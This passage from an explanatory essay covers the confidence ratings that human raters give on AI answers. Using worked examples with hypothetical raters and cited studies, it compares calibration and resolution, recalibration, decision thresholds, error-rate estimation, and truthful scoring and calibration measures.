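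Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2021), in *Metacognitive Improvement*, suspected that the rewards and instructions had produced the benefit instead. They repeated this kind of training with rewards in every session and instructions that matched the reward scheme. The benefit disappeared, and they found moderate evidence that the training had no effect. Because the study was preregistered and removed both flaws, it considerably weakens the case for such training, but it doesn't rule out other methods.

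Asking the same person for a second confidence rating may be more promising. In *Think twice*, people reconsidered their confidence in a visual judgment, and the average of their two ratings was more informative than the first rating alone. This is probably because each rating contains some random error and averaging cancels part of it. An organiser could easily try this with AI answers, but would have to recalibrate the averages.

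These studies used simple visual tasks that gave participants little to look up or reason about. Training could help more when people check an AI's explanation, for example by teaching them how to find the weakest step of an argument. But no study described here has shown that such training raises the resolution of people's confidence in AI answers.

### When a correction stops working

Recalibration copies any mistakes in the trusted labels. Suppose 90% of the answers B rates at 95% are correct. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, only 82% of those answers will appear correct, and the organiser will make B too cautious. Errors that the raters and the labellers share do more damage. If both accept the same persuasive wrong answers, B's ratings will look better than they are, and recalibration will preserve the overconfidence.

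A change in the AI system can also turn a good correction into a bad one. In the earlier example where the share of correct answers rises from 70% to 95%, the answers B rates at 60% are now correct 84% of the time, and those B rates at 95% are correct almost 99% of the time. The old correction still turns these ratings into 40% and 90%, which gives a reliability term of 0.056, compared with 0.016 for B's original numbers. An organiser who knows the new base rate can fix this by multiplying the corrected odds by the new odds of a correct answer divided by the old ones. Here the factor is 19/(7/3), or about 8.1, which turns 40% and 90% into the right values. But this works only if the new errors are about as easy to spot as the old ones.

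Raters can also change how they use the scale. The participants who saw the cautious display did so considerably within a session that averaged about an hour. A correction fitted to their first ratings would have turned a later 95% into about 70%, although such ratings were by then right about 83% of the time. The same could happen when an organiser tells raters that they are overconfident and continues to correct their ratings, because the raters and the organiser would both be compensating for the same error. To avoid this, the organiser can keep mixing labelled answers into the work and refit the correction as they accumulate, as Epping and colleagues recommend for crowd averages.

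## Which property each oversight task needs

How much a rater's miscalibration or poor discrimination matters depends on what the organiser does with the ratings. Raters A, B and C make good test cases because each has a different weakness. A gave all 100 answers 70% confidence, and 70 were correct. B gave 60 answers 95% confidence (54 were correct) and the other 40 answers 60% (16 were correct). C gave the correct answers 60% and the wrong ones 40%.

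### Choosing answers to recheck

Suppose the organiser can recheck only 30 of the 100 answers and picks the ones with the lowest confidence. A's ratings are all tied, so the organiser chooses at random and finds 9 of the 30 errors on average. With B, the organiser chooses from the 40 answers rated at 60%, of which 24 are wrong, and finds 18 errors on average. With C, the organiser finds all 30 errors, because the 30 answers C rated at 40% are the wrong ones.

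Only the order of the ratings matters for this task, so C's calibration, the worst of the three, does no harm. Recalibration would turn C's 40% into 0%, but the organiser would recheck the same answers.

The AUC describes the ranking over the whole scale, but an organiser can recheck only a certain number of answers. Raters E and F, the two calibrated raters with equal resolution on 600 answers, have AUCs of 0.778 and 0.789. With 100 rechecks, an organiser finds 100 errors using E's ratings and about 79 using F's. With 300 rechecks, the organiser finds 200 using E's and about 237 using F's. An organiser who knows the budget should therefore count the errors found at that budget on a labelled sample.

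### Accepting or rejecting at a threshold

Now suppose that the organiser must accept or reject each answer. Passing a wrong answer costs *w* and rejecting a correct one costs *r*. If the probability that an answer is correct is *p*, accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*w* and rejecting it has an expected cost of *pr*. Accepting is cheaper when

*p* > *w*/(*w* + *r*).

This is the standard threshold in cost-sensitive classification. If passing a wrong answer costs 4 and rejecting a correct one costs 1, the threshold is 0.8. If both cost 1, it is 0.5. The table shows the total cost for 100 answers, using the raters' original and recalibrated confidence ratings.

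| Rater | Threshold 0.8, own numbers | Threshold 0.8, recalibrated | Threshold 0.5, own numbers | Threshold 0.5, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 70 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 30 | 22 |
| C | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With A's or C's ratings and a threshold of 0.8, the organiser rejects every answer, including all 70 correct ones. C's ratings separate correct answers from wrong ones perfectly, but the organiser does no better with them than with A's until someone recalibrates them. With B's ratings, the organiser passes 6 wrong answers at a cost of 24 and rejects 16 correct ones at a cost of 16.

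When accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, C's numbers work perfectly without recalibration because 60% and 40% are on opposite sides of the threshold. B's numbers are both above it, so the organiser accepts every answer, including 30 wrong ones. Recalibration lowers B's 60% to 40%, so the organiser rejects those 40 answers and makes 22 errors in total instead of 30.

The reliability term doesn't show when miscalibration will lead to worse decisions. B's numbers are equally miscalibrated in both cases, but at a threshold of 0.8 this doesn't change any decisions, because 95% and 90% are both above the threshold and 60% and 40% are both below it. If the threshold is fixed, each stated probability only needs to be on the same side of it as the corresponding success rate. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) makes the same point about medical classifiers,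 and adds that a calibrated score is useful because its users know how to move the threshold if the base rate or the harm from each kind of error changes.

*Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) notes that the Brier score summarises all thresholds at once. The score is the area under the Murphy curve, which plots the loss at each threshold. C's score of 0.16 combines no loss between 0.4 and 0.6 with high losses elsewhere. B's score is almost the same, but B has the lower loss between 0.6 and 0.9. An organiser who knows the losses from errors should compare raters at the relevant threshold instead.

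Some organisers can also send doubtful answers to an expert. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) criticises traditional cost-sensitive methods for lacking this option and for relying on probabilities that may be miscalibrated. Suppose an expert review costs 0.5 and is always correct, while the other costs stay at 4 and 1. Review is then the cheapest choice for any answer whose probability of being correct is between 50% and 87.5%. If the organiser uses the raters' own probabilities, the cost falls from 70 to 50 for A and from 70 to 35 for C, because the organiser reviews answers instead of rejecting them. For B the cost rises from 40 to 44, because the organiser reviews the answers that B rated at 60%, although only 40% of them are correct and rejecting them would be cheaper.

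If a rater's numbers are unreliable, the organiser can use labelled answers to find the cut-off with the lowest average loss instead of using the formula. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) compares these approaches for models that either act automatically or pass a case on for review. When a wrong action counted as much as ten reviews, the formula worked almost as well as a fitted cut-off for a calibrated model, with average losses of 0.248 and 0.234 per case. When a wrong action counted as much as a hundred reviews, the fitted cut-off depended on a few errors, and for one model its average loss on new data was 0.90 per case, compared with 0.59 for the formula.

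### Estimating the overall error rate

An organiser may only want to know how often the AI is wrong. One estimate is 1 minus the rater's mean confidence, which is exact if the mean confidence equals the base rate. The true error rate here is 30%, and the estimates are 30% for A, 19% for B and 46% for C. C is the best rater for finding errors but gives the least accurate estimate of their frequency.

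Estimating the error rate doesn't require calibration. Rater D is off by 20 points at both confidence levels, but the errors cancel, and D's mean confidence of 75% matches the success rate exactly. Counting verdicts instead of averaging confidence changes the result. A and B consider every answer more likely right than wrong, so they give no "wrong" verdicts and their estimated error rate is 0. C's verdicts give exactly 30%.

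A's estimate is correct only because A already knew the AI's usual accuracy. The organiser needs labels to check it, and discrimination becomes useful once they are available. The organiser can average the ratings over a large set of answers, then add the mean of outcome minus rating from a labelled sample. Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator. Its error depends on how much those differences vary. With 100 labels, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points for A, which is no better than using the labels alone. It is about 3.9 points for recalibrated B and 0 for recalibrated C.

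### Weighting raters and making training labels

When several people judge the same answer, calibration puts their numbers on a common scale, and resolution indicates how much weight to give each person. A gave 70% and C gave 40% to the six wrong answers that B rated at 95%. The average is 68%, so an organiser with a threshold of 50% would accept all six.

Recalibration changes the three ratings to 70%, 90% and 0%. Their average is 53%, so the organiser would still accept the answers. The remaining problem is that A, who knows nothing about individual answers, counts as much as C. If we weight the recalibrated ratings by resolution (0 for A, 0.06 for B and 0.21 for C), the average falls to 20% and the organiser rejects all six answers. Weights based on the raters' original Brier scores would not help much, because those scores range only from 0.16 to 0.21. Weighting by resolution is still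 only a rule of thumb, because it would give a low weight to each of DeGroot's two raters, who could find every error together but not alone.

Training labels also need resolution more than calibration. A model trained on A's ratings can at best learn to output 70% for every answer. A model trained on C's ratings can learn to separate right answers from wrong ones, but its probabilities will stay between 40% and 60%. If the organiser first converts the ratings to "correct" or "wrong" at a 50% threshold, C's labels are all accurate, but A and B label every answer "correct", so a model learns nothing about errors from their labels.

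A model's output, like a rater's, can be recalibrated after training. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* describes an overcautious blood-cell classifier trained on averaged human probabilities. Its reliability term was 0.036, and a one-parameter correction lowered this to 0.005 without changing the classifier's accuracy.

### When the AI improves

If the AI's accuracy rises from 70% to 90% and A keeps saying 70%, A's reliability term rises from 0 to 0.2² = 0.04. But A's Brier score improves from 0.21 to 0.13, because the uncertainty term falls from 0.21 to 0.09. An organiser who tracked only the Brier score would think A was getting better.

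The table shows what happens to all three raters if B and C give each rating to the same share of correct answers and the same share of wrong answers as before.

| Rater | Errors found in 30 rechecks | Cost at threshold 0.8 | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 → 3 | 70 → 90 | 30% → 30% |
| B | 18 → 8 | 40 → 29 | 19% → 15% |
| C | 30 → 10 | 70 → 90 | 46% → 42% |

The true error rate is now 10%. At a threshold of 0.8, the organiser who trusts A still rejects everything, for a loss of 90. Accepting everything would give a loss of 40, so A's outdated ratings are worse than none. The rankings are much less affected, and 30 rechecks chosen using B's ratings still find 8 of the 10 remaining errors.

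An outdated recalibration also increases losses. At a threshold of 0.5, the organiser accepts everything when using B's own numbers, and the loss is now 10. With the old correction, the organiser still rejects the answers that B rated at 60%, and the loss is about 23. C's correction remains perfect, because answers that C rates at 60% are always correct whatever the base rate.

Real raters may change their habits when errors become rare. Epping and colleagues also reanalysed two experiments in which 96 students classified blood cells after learning what share of them were cancerous. The rarer the cancerous cells were, the larger the share of them the students missed. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of those on average, and the majority vote of seven students missed even more. Some increase is reasonable, because a doubtful cell is less likely to be cancerous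 when cancerous cells are rare. But if the same happens with AI answers, a more accurate AI will make fewer errors, people will be more likely to miss each one, and adding raters may not help.

### What scores and payments reward

People may adapt to the measure an organiser uses to score or pay them. If that measure is the AUC, they have a reason to rank the answers honestly but no reason to care whether they write 70% or 90%. If it is resolution, they can get a perfect score by never writing the same number twice. If it is the ECE, they can do very well by stating the base rate every time, as A does.

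The Brier score rewards honesty because it is strictly proper, and it also rewards effort. If A read the answers and learned to separate them as well as recalibrated B does, A's score would improve from 0.21 to 0.15. But the extra pay for this effort may be small. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* paid participants $4 with a probability of 1 minus their Brier score. Under that scheme, A would earn $3.16 on average without reading anything, and recalibrated B would earn $3.40. In that experiment, half of the cells were cancerous, so someone who always said 50% would have had a 75% chance of winning, and 77% of participants won.

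Paying raters to state better probabilities doesn't by itself enable them to do so. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* cites earlier research in which proper scoring rules failed to improve people's calibration. Payments based on the Brier score also combine calibration and resolution, so B and C would earn almost the same.

The Brier score even rewards raters for knowing the base rate, since always saying 70% about our 100 answers scores better than always saying 50%. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, prove that no proper score can avoid this if it averages a separate score for each answer. An organiser can reduce the problem by telling all the raters the base rate in advance.

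Some organisers convert the Brier score to a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the rater's score to the score from always stating the base rate. The skill score is still proper if the base rate comes from other data. If it comes from the answers being scored, the divisor depends on the outcomes. Jolliffe and Stephenson point out that the skill score is then proper only in the limit of a large sample. Suppose a rater believes that each of ten answers independently has a 70% chance of being correct. The skill score is undefined when all ten are right or all are wrong. If those cases are excluded, the rater would maximise the expected skill score by stating about 73%. With 100 answers, the best statement is about 70.4%.

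### Calibration measures and truthful reports

The ECE fails to reward effort and, worse, can penalise a rater for stating the true probabilities when the sample is finite. Suppose B learns to give 60 answers a 90% chance and 40 answers a 40% chance, and is exactly right. Over repeated samples of 100 answers, B's ECE would average about 0.043 because of chance alone. If B said 70% for every answer, it would average about 0.031. B can therefore look better calibrated by withholding useful information.

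Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) show in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that this flaw is general. They call a measure *truthful* if a rater who knows the true probabilities can't get a lower expected error by stating anything else. None of the existing calibration measures they considered was truthful. For all of those measures, replacing every rating with the rater's average rating never increased the error, whatever the outcomes. They warn that a doctor assessed by such a measure would have a reason to misreport a patient's tumour risk.

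The cause is the small-sample noise in each bin. Since each bin adds about the same amount to the usual squared error, however few answers it holds, a rater who uses fewer different numbers gets less noise. Hartline and colleagues remove this advantage by changing the weights. They add up the differences between rating and outcome in each bin, square each sum, add the squares and divide by *N*². If the ratings are *p* and the true probabilities are *q*, the expected result is

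(1/*N*²) × [Σ over bins of (sum of *p* − *q*)² + sum over all answers of *q*(1 − *q*)].

The last term doesn't depend on how the rater fills the bins, and the rest is 0 when every *p* equals *q*. Their own measure uses two bins with a random boundary and averages over all possible boundaries, so the organiser doesn't have to pick bin edges.

With answers drawn at random, this measure averages 0.0015 for B's true probabilities and 0.0021 for always saying 70%, so honest reporting now gets the lower error. These figures are the Brier scores, 0.15 and 0.21, divided by the 100 answers. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proves that any truthful measure of this kind gives the more informative of two calibrated forecasters an expected error no higher than the other's. In a small sample, then, a truthful calibration measure also gives some credit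 for resolution.

Lu and colleagues also tested image classifiers at different stages of training. With an ordinary calibration error, changing the number of bins could reverse the relationship between accuracy and measured calibration. With truthful measures, the more accurate classifiers consistently had lower errors. But the guarantee applies only to forecasters that are close to calibrated, which many human raters are not. On our original ratings, the two-bin measure ranks A first and C last.

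A rater who sees each result before judging the next answer has another way to game the calibration measure. Suppose the rater honestly says 50% about 30 answers, and 18 turn out to be correct. The rater then says 50% about six answers that they know are wrong. Now 18 of the 36 answers rated at 50% are correct, so the calibration error at that rating disappears. The Brier score would penalise this, because the rater could have said 0% about those six.

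Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, use a similar example to show that standard calibration measures are far from truthful when results arrive one at a time. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) notes that U-calibration, which is based on how forecasts perform in decisions, has the same flaw. The 2024 paper proposes computing the error on a random subset of the answers. Raters don't know which past errors will count, so they gain little by compensating for them, and honest ratings produce an error within a constant factor of the lowest possible.

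Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) proved in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that no measure can be exactly truthful if it approaches 0 for calibrated forecasters and stays above 0 for miscalibrated ones. Every such measure sometimes rewards a false report, even if the outcomes are independent. In their proof, the honest forecasts happen to look badly miscalibrated so far, and a false report improves the record. Such cases can be very rare, though. The researchers also constructed measures for which the possible gain from a false report shrinks almost exponentially with the number of forecasts, partly by adding a small multiple of the Brier score.

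An organiser can avoid the sequential problem by withholding results until the raters have finished. MacKay likewise recommends that tournaments collect all forecasts in advance, so that players can't change their strategy according to their rank. But raters then can't learn from feedback as they work. It is often simpler to pay by the Brier score and use calibration measures only for diagnosis.

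### Which property should come first

The argument for putting resolution first is that other people can correct a rater's numbers but can't supply information the rater never had. At a threshold of 0.8, recalibration reduces the cost of using C's ratings from 70 to 0, but no relabelling of A's ratings can reduce their cost below 70. With equal costs, B's ratings still have a cost of 22 after recalibration, because the group B rated at 60% contains both right and wrong answers. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) calls this remaining variation *grouping loss*. Reducing it requires someone who can tell the right answers in a group from the wrong ones.

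Those who put calibration first can reply that recalibration needs trusted labels, and that organisers often ask for confidence ratings because they can't check every answer. Labels are hardest to get for hard tasks, where even experts may struggle to produce them. If the organiser must apply a threshold of 0.8 to the raw ratings, B's loss is 40 and C's is 70, although C's resolution is more than three times B's.

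The number of labels needed depends on the rater and the threshold. To use C's ratings at a threshold of 0.8, the organiser only has to show that more than 80% of the answers C rates at 60% are correct. Fourteen labels from that group would be enough if all 14 answers were correct, since the chance of that would be less than 5% if the true rate were only 80%. At a threshold of 0.99, the same standard requires about 300 labels. B's ratings are harder to correct at a threshold of 0.5, because the organiser must distinguish a success rate of 40% from one of 50%. By the usual formula, the organiser needs about 150 labels from the group B rated at 60% to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and the correction then saves only 8 per 100 answers.

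Recalibrating with too few labels can also backfire. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* reports that, at a threshold of 0.99, temperature scaling raised one model's cost from 0.83 to 1.01 per case. The paper treats this result as only suggestive because the difference came from five accepted errors instead of one among 1,000 cases.

Calibration, unlike resolution, also ensures that acting on a rater's probabilities is never worse on average than acting on the base rate alone, however little the rater knows. A miscalibrated rater can leave the organiser worse off than that. If a rater said 95% about all 100 answers, an organiser using a threshold of 0.8 would accept them all, for a total loss of 120, compared with 70 for rejecting them all.

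But this protection is hard to rely on without labels, because the organiser can't tell whether a rater is calibrated. B's and C's ratings alone don't show that B's 95% means 90% or that C's 60% means 100%. Past calibration is some evidence, but A's case shows how quickly it can become outdated when the AI improves. The reply therefore supports putting calibration first only where the organiser must use the raw numbers at a fixed threshold and has good reason to think earlier calibration results still apply.

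If the organiser can get even a modest number of labels, the rater with higher resolution is the better choice in the worked cases, because a correction that needs very few labels takes C from one of the two most expensive raters to the cheapest. Without labels, the organiser may be able to change the task so that it depends less on the exact confidence values. For example, rechecking the 30 answers that C trusts least finds every error, even if nobody knows what accuracy C's 40% corresponds to.
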